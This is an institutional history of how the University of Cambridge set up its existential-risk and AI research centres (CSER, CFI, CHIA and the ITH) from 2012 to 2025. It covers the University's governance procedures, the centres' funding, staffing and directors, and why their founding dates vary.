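# How Cambridge University established its existential-risk and AI centres, 2012 to 2025

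## How Cambridge creates departments, posts and research centres

Between 2012 and 2023 the University of Cambridge gained three research centres on existential risk and artificial intelligence (AI), and an institute to house them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was announced in November 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in October 2016, and the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) launched in July 2022. The institute that houses all three, the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), launched in November 2023.

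Cambridge "established" these centres in the ordinary sense of the word, but the University also uses it in a technical sense. It establishes a department or a professorship when its governing body approves a formal proposal, and the decision has a date, a text and usually a named source of money. The four dates above mark an announcement, an opening and two launches, not formal approvals. The rest of this section describes how the University makes something permanent and how much it can do without that process, to help show how far the technical sense applies to the centres.

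### The governing bodies and their documents

Cambridge's governing body is the Regent House, which consists of more than 7,200 academics, senior researchers and senior administrators from the University and its colleges. According to the University's guide *The Regent House* (2023), its members can accept, reject or request amendments to proposals from two smaller bodies, the Council and the General Board. The Council is the principal executive and policy-making body. The General Board is responsible for academic and educational policy and answers to the Council. The University lists fifteen members of the General Board: the Vice-Chancellor as chair, eight people appointed by the Schools, four appointed by the Council, and two students.

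The Schools are six administrative groups of faculties, departments and other institutions. Each has its own council, and a case for a new professorship normally goes through that council before reaching the General Board.

The University's highest rules are its Statutes, and changing one requires the approval of the monarch in the Privy Council. Below them are Special Ordinances and Ordinances, and the General Board can make some Ordinances on its own authority. Proposals to change any of these rules appear in the *Cambridge University Reporter*, the University's official journal, which usually comes out weekly in term. Three kinds of document in the *Reporter* are relevant here.

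A Report is a reasoned proposal that ends with recommendations. At least thirteen days after it is published, the University holds a Discussion, a meeting at which members of the Regent House and others may comment. The *Reporter* prints the remarks, and the body that issued the Report replies to them. A Grace is the resolution to which the Regent House agrees. Under the Statutes of the University of Cambridge, the Council must authorise every Grace before it can go forward. A Notice gives information. For simple business, the Council can skip the Report and Discussion and submit a Grace alone or with an explanatory Notice.

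Most Graces pass without a vote, so the Regent House's approval often means that nobody objected in time. A Grace takes effect at 4 p.m. on the second Friday after publication, usually nine days later, unless the Vice-Chancellor withdraws it, the Council calls a ballot, or at least 25 members ask for a ballot or an amendment. Twenty-five is about one member in 290, so a determined minority can force a vote quite easily.

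### A department by the full procedure

The Bennett School of Public Policy is a useful example because Cambridge established it through the longer process. It is also unusual, as the BBC's *New centre to explore how AI can help business* reported the University's description of it as the first major new academic department at Cambridge this century.

The School grew out of the Bennett Institute for Public Policy. In the Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department* (2024), dated 17 December, the Board proposed to replace the Institute with a Department of Public Policy inside the Faculty of Human, Social and Political Science. The Vice-Chancellor had already accepted £10 million from the Peter Bennett Foundation, and the University was to match this. Four academics would move from the Department of Politics and International Studies, two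 of them with their professorships, and the Institute's staff would also transfer. The proposed starting date was 1 August 2025.

The Board asked the Regent House to create the department, reassign the two professorships, raise the number of departments in the Faculty from four to five, and rewrite the rules of the endowment fund. An endowment is capital that the University keeps and invests so that the income pays for something indefinitely. This fund's income would go towards the head's post, at least two lectureships or other teaching offices, visiting fellowships and the department's general support. The Board would make the internal arrangements itself. These provided for an executive committee, an advisory board with at least four outside members, and a head whom the Board would appoint for five years, with the possibility of five more.

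The Discussion was held by videoconference on 21 January 2025. The only person to comment on the proposal was G. R. Evans, an emeritus professor of medieval theology and intellectual history. Her main complaint, printed in the Cambridge University Reporter (2025), was about vocabulary. She pointed out that creating a School requires a Special Ordinance, while creating faculties, departments and "other institutions" under the General Board's supervision requires Ordinances. The word "institute" has no fixed place in this scheme. The word and its variants appear well over five hundred times in the Statutes and Ordinances, sometimes as a verb, and Evans thought the Regent House should consider what an institute is constitutionally.

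This did not stop the department, but it matters for any Cambridge body with "institute" in its name, including the ITH. The name alone does not show a body's formal standing, so one has to look for the Ordinance.

The Council put the proposal to the Regent House in the Cambridge University Reporter's *Grace submitted to the Regent House on 19 February 2025* (2025). It would pass on 28 February, just over ten weeks after the Board had signed its Report, unless it was withdrawn or put to a ballot. The plan went ahead, and by July the General Board was assigning a further professorship to the new department. The Board called the post "key to the launch" of the School in the Cambridge University Reporter's *Establishment of a Professorship of Public Policy* (2025).

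The Bennett School was created by the full procedure with £10 million in funding, but it began without its own Degree Committee, the body that recommends postgraduate courses and oversees their examination. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Degree Committees* (2026) announced that the General Board had agreed to set one up because the School planned to offer more postgraduate courses. The committee will be established on 1 October 2026, fourteen months after the School began.

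### Professorships and other posts

The Bennett Professorship of Public Policy, funded by Peter Bennett's first gift to public policy at Cambridge, is an example of how the University used to create professorships. The council of the relevant School made the academic case, and Bennett gave a £2.5 million endowment. The Resource Management Committee, which examines how the University will pay for new posts, reviewed the funding at its meeting on 12 October 2016. Three weeks later, the Board signed the *Report of the General Board on the establishment and re-establishment* (Cambridge University Reporter, 2016), which recommended establishing the professorship from October 2017.

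Some professorships are temporary. The same Report proposed a Professorship of Cell Biology for "a single tenure", meaning that the post exists for one holder and then lapses. The School of Clinical Medicine was to pay for it from its existing funds.

Nine years later the paperwork was shorter. For a Professorship of Data-intensive Mathematical Physics, again for a single tenure, the General Board published a Notice of a few paragraphs and the Council submitted a Grace in the same issue, with no Report or Discussion. The funding check remained but was lighter. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Establishment of a Professorship of Data-intensive Mathematical Physics* (2025) records that the committee's chair approved the arrangements alone, under delegated authority, on 1 May 2025. For the public policy post of that July, the committee's members gave their approval by circulating papers.

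The difference reflects a change in the rules. The University's old Statute allowed the Regent House to create a professorship by Grace only "after consideration of a Report of the General Board". In November 2021 the Council and the General Board proposed to remove that condition. They argued in the Cambridge University Reporter (2021) that Cambridge had to recruit quickly against competitors, that donors and companies offering to fund a post expected a prompt answer, and that people rarely commented at Discussions on the substance of such proposals anyway. The Notice would still have to state where the money came from, and 25 members could still force a ballot.

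Two people contributed to the Discussion, which the Cambridge University Reporter (2021) printed on 1 December. Evans opposed the change. She argued that the professorships a donor wants in a hurry might be the ones that need a slower look, and that a Discussion could catch mistakes before a Grace went through. G. P. Allen, secretary to the Board of Scrutiny, which examines the University's accounts and the Council's annual report on behalf of the Regent House, welcomed the change. He thought it would save a few weeks, though he recalled occasional trouble over donor-funded professorships, including concerns about the source of the funds. For this modest saving of time, the University gave up the only guaranteed public occasion for questions about a particular donor's chair.

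The Regent House approved the change by a Grace of 8 December 2021, and the Queen in Council approved it on 19 July 2022 (Cambridge University Reporter, 2022). Anyone tracing a full professorship should therefore find a Report if it was established before the summer of 2022, and at least a Notice and a Grace if it was established later.

Most posts are created without a Report or a Grace. The 2021 proposal concerned only professorships at Grade 12, the top of the University's scale. Professorships at Grade 11, associate professorships and assistant professorships already went through a separate process that required neither. Below these are "unestablished" posts, which are not formal University offices. Evans complained that authorities below the General Board were making these appointments freely, and quoted the Council's December 2018 count of 381 different job titles for unestablished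 research staff alone. A research centre can therefore be staffed by people in fixed-term posts, which last for a stated period, usually the life of the grant that pays for them, and can begin and end without the Regent House hearing of them.

### Centres inside other institutions

The rules that Evans listed in 2025 apply to bodies that the General Board supervises directly. A new centre can avoid these rules, and does not need a new department, if it starts inside one of those bodies. The existing body must agree to act as host, and it supplies administration and a place in the University's structure. The centre also needs a grant or gift to pay salaries, and usually a management board to choose its work and answer to the funder. CSER began this way, hosted by the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH).

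Before 2025, the Bennett Institute could do nearly everything a department does, but it relied on the Department of Politics and International Studies for the formal powers. It had its own staff and an endowment fund with an entry in the Ordinances, and it had raised research money from sources as varied as the White House and indigenous Australian campaigners. Its staff supervised doctoral students, but those students belonged to the department. The Institute had also helped to expand a master's course in public policy which, by Evans's account, was the department's too.

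A centre set up this way is vulnerable because its host can change priorities and its funders can decline to renew their support. If the centre has no regulations of its own, nothing in the University's legislation requires it to continue.

CRASSH itself has a firmer formal basis. Its constitution, in the ordinances of the University of Cambridge, makes it an institution "independent of any Faculty or Department", within the School of Arts and Humanities and under the supervision of the General Board, with a management committee. Its Director also has a seat on the School's council under a 2018 University ordinance. The other members are one representative from each of eight Faculty Boards, the Director of the Language Centre, two elected students and up to two people co-opted by the council. The Director of CRASSH and the Faculty Boards' representatives count towards the quorum, but the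 Director of the Language Centre does not.

Neither CSER nor CFI appears on the list, although by then CSER had been announced more than five years earlier and CFI had been open for well over a year. The 2019 version of the University of Cambridge ordinance has the same two directors' seats and none for either centre. Neither centre therefore had a seat by right on the kind of body that makes the academic case for new professorships. They may still have had influence, since the council could have co-opted someone from them for a year or so, and the institutions hosting them could have spoken on their behalf.

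### Five tests

A claim that Cambridge "established" a centre may rest on any of several events, sometimes years apart. Five tests help to separate them.

1. **Announcement.** Who said publicly that the centre would exist, and when? An announcement can come before there is any money or staff, and it commits the University to very little.
2. **Host.** Which existing institution took the centre in, or does the centre have regulations of its own, as CRASSH does?
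3. **Money.** Who paid, how much and for how long? An endowment such as Bennett's £2.5 million can support a professor indefinitely, whereas a grant has an end date.
4. **Posts.** Which jobs did the money create, and are they permanent, for a single holder, or fixed-term?
5. **Power to teach for a degree.** Has the General Board approved a course, and which Degree Committee oversees it? Approval of a new master's subject can appear as a simple Notice, without a Grace, and the ITH's degrees reached the *Reporter* through notices in 2024. A centre may teach for years under another body's committee before it has one of its own, if it ever does.

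## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: from announcement to staffed centre

For its first nine months, CSER consisted of an announcement, a website and a growing list of advisers, with no premises or long-term funding. By August 2013 CRASSH had agreed to host it, but the first postdoctoral researcher did not start work for another two years.

### The proposal of November 2012

CSER grew out of a chance meeting between Huw Price, who had become a professor of philosophy at Cambridge in October 2011, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype. Tallinn, who had been warning people about advanced AI, told Price that in his pessimistic moments he rated an accident involving AI as a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price was intrigued to hear this from someone with such a solid background in the industry, and in Cambridge he introduced Tallinn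 to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former President of the Royal Society. Rees had written about catastrophic risk, most directly in *Our Final Century* (2003).

The University of Cambridge described these events in a press release on 25 November 2012, in more cautious terms than many later retellings. It said the three men had "come together to propose a new centre at Cambridge" and had formed an alliance aimed at establishing it. Academics were signing up as advisers, and Price described what he hoped the centre would become. The University announced no host, budget, jobs or opening date, and did not mention approval by any of its governing bodies.

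Still, the release came from the University's own communications office and gave the centre a full name, an abbreviation and a web address. A reader could easily conclude that Cambridge had decided to create it. ITPro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* described the centre as "proposed" but also reported that it would open on campus the following year.

Price's case for putting the centre in a university was partly about reputation. He accepted that some of the founders' concerns could seem like science fiction, but argued that if the risks were real, this image added to the danger by keeping them outside serious research. Cambridge could give them "prominence and academic respectability". The founders were franker in their statement of purpose, which appears in CSER's *About us*. They wanted Cambridge to devote a little of its brainpower to human survival, and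 to lend the cause some of the prestige its scientists had earned over the centuries. They were asking for the University's name at least as much as its money, which helps to explain how the project could go public before it had funding.

### A host, a donor and a borrowed manager

After the announcement, Price approached the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group already working on existential risk, about applying for grants together. In January 2013, about two months after the press release and before CSER had an institutional home, the two groups asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price and Rees led the bid, CSER's first large grant application, with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta.

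Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's academic manager, gave the fullest account of what happened next in *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, published in August 2013. He acknowledged that the founders had announced CSER before they had a physical research centre or long-term funding. They could now make its establishment "official", he wrote, because CRASSH would host it and provide logistical support. Another Cambridge body, the Centre for Science and Policy, would help it reach policymakers.

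Ó hÉigeartaigh used "official" to mean that a host had agreed. He did not report a decision by the General Board or the Regent House. CRASSH was probably a convenient host because it belongs to no faculty, and CSER's subject, which ranged from engineered viruses to climate change, did not fit obviously within any single one. Two years later, the School of Arts and Humanities still described CSER modestly as an "interdisciplinary initiative housed in" CRASSH (University of Cambridge (2015)).

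Tallinn supplied the first money. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the gift generous but did not give a figure. It paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach and staff time for writing grant applications. It also bought out part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time so that he could act as CSER's first manager for six to twelve months, while FHI in Oxford hired part-time staff to cover some of his work there.

### The search for research money

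Some of CSER's supporters disliked the emphasis on fundraising. One reader of LessWrong, the forum where Ó hÉigeartaigh had posted his update, found it strange that the organisers were not donating their own money or volunteering. The reader complained that the result was "more fighting for funds than actual x-risks resistance" ("x-risks" means existential risks), and added that the best-known work on the subject, by Bostrom and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had appeared without any visible funding.

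Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the organisers were giving both money and time. Tallinn had provided the seed funding and was also supporting FHI and other organisations, while Price and Rees were not rich enough to pay for a research centre. All three were putting in time, and he thought they should spend it on contacts only they could make and leave the paperwork to people like him. Bostrom had received funding too, from the Oxford Martin School. Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that a centre that won money from respected academic funders would look more reputable than one funded by its own founders.

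The facts favoured Ó hÉigeartaigh, since the reader had overlooked Tallinn's gift. But the reader had a point about how CSER was using its money, because much of the early funding went on looking for more. This continued when two more donors came forward. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours, and Victoria Elenowitz was managing director of the New York investment fund Golden Seeds. CSER did not say how much they gave, but their gifts were to support a year of workshops, lectures, networking and publicity, along with more grant-writing and fundraising.

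Academic funders turned CSER down at first. The European Research Council ranked the joint bid highly but rejected it in the final round. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the bid had always been unlikely to succeed, because the applicants were asking for a lot of money for work outside the traditional academic disciplines. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also ranked a CSER proposal highly and rejected it. The rejections delayed hiring. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected a European grant to let CSER start hiring a full research team in the spring of 2014, but the first researcher arrived about a year and a half after that.

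The largest grant of CSER's early years came from a private foundation instead. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists the award as $2,744,668 for a project that Price would direct from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. CSER and FHI also shared a £1 million grant for policy and technical research on AI. CSER reported that this money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with existential risk.

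### The first researchers

In March 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then signing himself Executive Director, announced that recent fundraising had made "full research operations" possible. He wrote in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)* that CSER wanted to hire up to four people in its first round. It had three projects ready: one on ethics with Dasgupta, one on spotting future threats with the conservation biologist William Sutherland, and one on responsible innovation with Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy. Applicants could also propose their own research in up to 1,500 words.

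Another LessWrong reader, who seemed to be considering an application, asked who would supervise a postdoctoral researcher at CSER and what job that person could get afterwards. In an ordinary department, a postdoctoral researcher works under a senior person in the same field. CSER had no field of its own, and the reader wondered which department ought to own "All the things that might possibly go wrong that would make us all die". Price replied that most of the researchers would publish in the journals of their home disciplines and go on to careers there. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CSER would borrow supervisors where it had none. He had recently planned a project on cooling the climate with sulphate particles, in which the researcher would have spent part of the time with a specialist's group in Germany, but the funder rejected it. These answers were reasonable, but they show how much a small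 hosted centre depended on the goodwill of academics employed elsewhere.

The round produced three appointments. Shahar Avin, who had trained in the philosophy of science, came from Google in September 2015. Yang Liu, who worked on logic and decision theory, came from Columbia University in October, and Bonnie Wintle of the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis was due to join in February 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had left FHI, was now CSER's full-time Executive Director. Price was Academic Director, with funding for half of his time, and kept his chair in the Philosophy Faculty.

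The Templeton grant probably did not pay for the first researchers, at least to begin with. Avin started before the grant did, and he had applied to a separate project, "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, one of the original job adverts, describes this as a two-year project and the post as fixed-term. The Templeton posts came in the next round, which CSER opened on 5 October with *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015). Three were for researchers and one was for an academic project manager, a role that Ó hÉigeartaigh considered CSER's biggest bottleneck. He hoped to have nine or ten postdoctoral researchers within a year or so.

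CSER grew quickly, and at one stage had fourteen full-time staff, but its jobs remained tied to particular grants. The first Templeton award ran out in September 2018, and a smaller one of $1,606,435 began fourteen months later. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* lists Rees as the project's director and 30 November 2022 as its last day. In late 2019 CSER advertised a research post in communication and outreach, with funding promised until that same date. In early 2020 it reported that it had filled three posts on the Templeton project and had recruited for up to four others on a different grant, which would end in August 2024. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also given CSER more than $200,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

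The two Templeton grants totalled about $4.35 million, more than Peter Bennett's endowment for a permanent professorship. They created no permanent post at CSER because they funded two three-year research projects. When each project ended, CSER had to find other funding for the people who had worked on it.

### Why the founding date varies

Different accounts date CSER to 2012, 2013 or 2015, and each date refers to a real event.

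The 2012 date is the date of CSER's announcement, and the University itself has adopted it. In *Existential Risk*, a submission to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of British universities' research and its effects, the University stated that Price, Rees and Tallinn had founded CSER in November 2012, and it dated the centre's research from the same year. However, of the nine researchers it listed, only Price and Dasgupta had worked at Cambridge before April 2015. Research by people connected with CSER may well go back to 2012, but the centre had no research team then.

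The 2013 date has two likely origins. Press reports in 2012 said that the centre would open the next year, and in August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh could call it officially established because CRASSH had agreed to host it.

The case for 2015 is based on staffing. Ó hÉigeartaigh became a Cambridge employee in April 2015, the first postdoctoral researcher arrived in September and the Templeton project began in October. CRASSH later credited Ó hÉigeartaigh with taking CSER "from concept to physical centre" and with helping to develop the Leverhulme Centre in 2015.

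A search of the *Reporter*'s issues from 2024 to 2026 found no notice establishing CSER, though an earlier issue could contain one. Without such a notice, the most accurate account is that the founders announced CSER in 2012, CRASSH agreed to host it in 2013, and it became a working research centre in 2015.

### The board and the early directors

Dasgupta chaired CSER's Management Board. The staff sent the board a report about every six months on their research, recruitment, events and dealings with governments, and CSER published a version of the 2019 report for its supporters. By the time Matthew Connelly was director, the centre's staff list included an Advisory Board of fifteen members and a secretary, but no Management Board. Rees, Tallinn, Sutherland, Doubleday and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, were on the Advisory Board; Price and Dasgupta were not. It is unclear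 whether it took over the Management Board's duties or, as its name suggests, only gave advice.

Catherine Rhodes, who had joined in January 2016, took over day-to-day leadership from Ó hÉigeartaigh as Executive Director in 2019 and held the post until 2021. According to CSER's *Catherine Rhodes*, she had spent the previous three years as an academic project manager, so she may well have filled the vacancy that had worried Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh later returned as Interim Director and still held that role in May 2023, when CSER named a permanent successor from outside Cambridge.

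### A five-year directorship and a one-year replacement

CSER (2023) announced on 15 May that Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would take over in July. He had co-directed Columbia's social science research institute for seven years and, before that, had run a research programme on planetary threats such as nuclear war and pandemics.

In *University of Cambridge* (2023), which describes a $1 million grant to CSER, the Future of Life Institute stated that its support over the previous year had allowed the centre to fund the directorship for a full five years, and that CSER could not otherwise have recruited a director. A funder has an interest in describing its grant this way, but the claim is plausible because the second Templeton grant had ended the previous November and CSER had no endowment for the post comparable to the one for the head of the Bennett School.

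Connelly was due to serve for five years from July 2023, but by November 2024 CSER was looking for his replacement because Columbia had offered him the job of Vice Dean for AI Initiatives. He agreed to stay on CSER's Advisory Board.

In *Director (Fixed term)*, CSER offered his successor one year in the first instance, rather than five, starting on 13 January 2025 or as soon as possible afterwards. The new director could work full-time or part-time, and could come on secondment from another employer. CSER called this an interim arrangement that would give it time to argue for a permanent directorship, which would depend on the success of its new master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. The duties included raising money and leading CSER's efforts "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University", so the centre's long-term place in Cambridge was still unsettled twelve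 years after the announcement. It is not clear why the post was shortened, or what happened to the money for the rest of Connelly's term.

The timetable was also awkward. The first students were due in October 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* (2024). A director who started a one-year contract in January 2025 would finish it about three months after the students arrived, before anyone had completed the course. Any early case for a permanent post would have had to rely on applications and enrolments.

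CSER appointed S. M. Amadae, a political scientist with a tenured post at the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and the effects of AI on government. She had already been one of the centre's research affiliates and had written with Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons. *Sonja Amadae* (Institute for Technology and Humanity) dates her arrival as director to March 2025, about two months after the date in the advert. By 23 May CSER (2025) was recruiting a part-time research assistant to work with her.

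The same Institute profile also calls her Professor of International and Global History. That title is almost certainly left over from Connelly's entry, since it matches his position at Columbia and has little to do with her field, so it is weak evidence that the directorship comes with a Cambridge chair. *Professor S. M. Amadae*, another listing on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's website, does not include the title.

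Amadae has stayed beyond the original year. A news item of 5 May 2026 about an open course on nuclear weapons, listed in the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* (2026), still describes her as CSER's director, fourteen months after she arrived. The University or CSER must have extended the arrangement, but it is unclear whether the directorship is now permanent.

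## The Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI: a ten-year grant and a company gift

After announcing their centre, CSER's founders spent nearly three years finding the money to staff it. When the University announced CFI on 3 December 2015, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, had already awarded it £10 million over ten years. CHIA started in July 2022 with researchers who already worked at Cambridge, and the University announced CHIA's first funder, Google, fifteen months later.

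### One bid per university

In January 2015 the Leverhulme Trust opened a competition for new research centres, offering each up to £10 million over ten years. According to its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the Trust wanted original, "disruptive" research that drew on several disciplines, and was open to somewhat riskier projects. This made it a better fit for Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh than the research councils, which had turned CSER down.

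Each university could lead only one bid, so Cambridge had to choose the future of AI over anything else its academics might have proposed. It is unclear how Cambridge chose. According to the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, Oxford's research office collected drafts for that later round and used peer review to pick one. If Cambridge did something similar in 2015, CFI won an internal competition before the Trust considered its bid. That would be much weaker backing than approval by the Regent House, but more than CSER could show from the University in 2012.

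The bid came out of CSER. When it announced the grant, the University of Cambridge (2015) acknowledged that Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to develop the bid. Price also credited CRASSH, CSER's host, saying that a proposal involving four universities could not have succeeded without CRASSH's "vision and expertise". In *Pioneering intelligent futures*, Price's own college, Trinity, described the roles of both CSER and CRASSH as "pivotal".

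The Leverhulme grant partly answers the complaint that CSER spent too much of its early money on fundraising. It was worth about $15 million, more than five times the Templeton award that CSER won in the same year, but it funded a separate centre, CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, explained that CFI would be independent but work closely with CSER. CSER's work on AI concentrated on catastrophic risk, whereas CFI would also study nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons, and the philosophical questions that advanced AI might raise.

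The Trust's rules may have encouraged this separation. In the 2018 round, the Trust refused to fund centres that duplicated existing work on a similar scale, and it required every winner's name to begin with "Leverhulme Centre for". The first winners' names all follow that pattern, so the 2015 rules were probably similar.

CFI was one of four winners in that first round. The others were centres for forensic science at Dundee, materials design at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). CFI was the only one led by a philosopher. When the Trust ran the competition again, it hoped for more bids from the humanities and social sciences, because many in the first round had come mainly from a physical or life science perspective.

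### Four universities and an executive director

Price became CFI's director. His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's Professor of Information Engineering and a specialist in machine learning. CFI called its three partner universities "spokes". Nick Bostrom led the spoke at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell the one at the University of California, Berkeley.

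CFI therefore had senior AI researchers at its partner universities from the start, whereas CSER had to borrow supervisors. But the partners would want some of the money. Oxford took part through Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and its parent, the Oxford Martin School. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the funding would allow his institute to expand its research significantly, although the centre would be in Cambridge.

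Ó hÉigeartaigh expected CFI to hire an executive director first, to start in October 2016, and most of its researchers from April 2017. In its advert, *Senior Research Associate*, the University of Cambridge asked for someone with a relevant doctorate who could talk credibly to academics and technologists in AI. The job went to Stephen Cave, whose arrival the University reported on 4 July 2016 in *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration*. Cave had a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and had spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat before returning to writing and academic work.

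CFI opened in October 2016. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed six projects, including one on regulating autonomous weapons and one on "value alignment", the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. The number later rose to ten. Price wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that each project had an academic leader and that most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher.

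CFI belonged to the University's School of Arts and Humanities. Applicants for the executive director's job sent their questions to the School's secretary, and ai@cam's *Stephen Cave* lists Cave as a Senior Research Associate in the Faculty of Philosophy. Some of CFI's researchers worked outside the humanities. In November 2016 it advertised a post on trust and transparency, shared with Ghahramani's field of machine learning, through the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Postdoc position to study Trust and Transparency aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

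Web searches for a notice in the *Reporter* establishing either CFI or CHIA found none, but could easily have missed one in an older issue. CFI may not have needed a notice, since it had a School to administer it and a grant to pay its staff.

### What £1 million a year could pay for

Spread evenly, the grant came to £1 million a year, or £250,000 for each of the four universities. The Trust's 2018 terms give a good idea of how a centre could spend the money, although the 2015 terms may have differed. At least 75% had to go on research staff, including research assistants, postgraduate students and replacement teachers for academics who gave time to the centre. The rest could cover related costs such as travel, computing and technical support.

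| Use of the money | Whole centre, per year | Average per university, per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research staff (at least 75%) | £750,000 | £187,500 |
| Related research costs (at most 25%) | £250,000 | £62,500 |
| Total | £1,000,000 | £250,000 |

In early 2025, Cambridge advertised a job as *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design* with a salary of £46,485 to £58,596. At that rate, £187,500 would cover three or four salaries, excluding pension contributions and employer's taxes. It would have covered more at 2016 salaries.

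The actual division of the money is unclear. Cambridge probably received more than a quarter, because it ran the centre and employed the executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across all the institutions. This fits the calculation, since £750,000 a year would allow £75,000 for each post, although the same money might also have had to pay for the executive director and any doctoral students.

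Under the 2018 terms, a centre could not use its grant for buildings or overheads (the general running costs that a university charges to research projects). The host had to provide offices and other support. If the same terms applied in 2015, Cambridge was also subsidising CFI, but nobody has published the amount.

The grant was also to be spent over ten years rather than kept as an endowment. The £10 million would have endowed four permanent chairs at the price of the Bennett Professorship. CFI could instead have a larger team, but its posts were temporary. The trust and transparency post was for three years, as was the post in PhilJobs' listing *Research Associate in the study of AI*, for a project on whether AI systems could be agents or persons. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped that a ten-year centre would help talented people have lasting careers in the field. CFI would still be there when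 their first contracts ended, which was not certain at CSER, but they still had to find another contract.

### Replacing the grant

Under the 2018 terms, the Trust would not normally give CFI a second grant, and left it to the centre or its university to find a way to continue. Ó hÉigeartaigh had said in 2015 that CFI would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of the original award.

The exact end date of the Leverhulme grant is unclear, but if its ten years began when CFI opened, they ended in October 2026. There is no sign of a single replacement on the same scale. CFI seems to have relied on several smaller sources of funding, some of which began well before the grant was due to end.

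The largest known example came from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation. In February 2022 it gave €3.8 million to a joint project on AI and human values led by Cave and the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel, according to the University of Bonn (2022). The University of Cambridge put CFI's share at nearly €2 million, less than a fifth of the Leverhulme grant. The money was for that project, which included designing tools and training to help AI developers avoid discrimination, so it could not simply cover the centre's general costs.

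That spring CFI also created the job of Associate Director (Development), initially for three years. According to the University of Cambridge's advert, *Senior Research Associate and Associate Director*, the associate director would have a key role in the centre's development, a word universities often use for fundraising.

Teaching brought CFI more durable support. In early 2025 it was recruiting two permanent assistant professors, one in ethical design and the other advertised as *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI*. The University justified the ethical design post by student demand and CFI's plans to expand its courses. It did not state who would pay the salary, but student fees are a likely source. Permanent lectureships are much more secure than research jobs on three-year grants, although they depend more on steady student numbers.

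Later that year CFI advertised for a research professor to act as executive director for one year from 1 January 2026, working 60% of full time. The post was a secondment open only to existing University staff. According to the University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, CFI needed someone to cover for Cave, by then its Academic Director, who was co-directing the ITH. The duties in Jobijoba's *Research professor and executive director*, a fuller copy of the advert, include fundraising and helping to plan the centre's long-term funding. Most executive directors of research centres do both, so the advert is weak evidence that CFI was running short of money as its main grant ended.

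CFI appointed Rachel Adams, the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's announcement, *Dr Rachel Adams*, lists no Cambridge job from which she might have been seconded, so CFI may have relaxed the restriction.

The University was still appealing for support in 2026. On its fundraising web page *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, it invited philanthropists and companies to become partners. By then CFI's only spokes were Imperial and Berkeley. Oxford was no longer listed by early 2025, and the reason is unclear.

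### CHIA's launch in 2022

CHIA's three leaders already held senior posts at Cambridge, so the University could appoint them without waiting for a grant. Anna Korhonen, the director, was Professor of Natural Language Processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Her co-directors were Per Ola Kristensson, Professor of Interactive Systems Engineering, and John Suckling, Director of Research in Psychiatric Neuroimaging.

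Mark Girolami of the Department of Engineering called CHIA a "University-wide Centre" in the launch announcement, Brierley's *Cambridge research centre puts people at the heart of AI*. The University named engineering, mathematics, philosophy and the social sciences as broad areas but did not publish a full list of participating departments. Korhonen was based in the Faculty of Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics, and Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), University of Cambridge* describes the centre as drawing researchers from all six Schools. This base was wider than CFI's, but until the ITH took CHIA in, it left open which institution would be responsible for the centre.

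In its launch announcement, CHIA said that the University "has established" it, but did not mention a decision by a governing body, a budget or a founding donor. CHIA was already looking for academic and industrial partners. Kristensson argued that AI research needed close contact with industry, policymakers, charities and the public to make a practical difference. Company funding was therefore consistent with the plan from the beginning.

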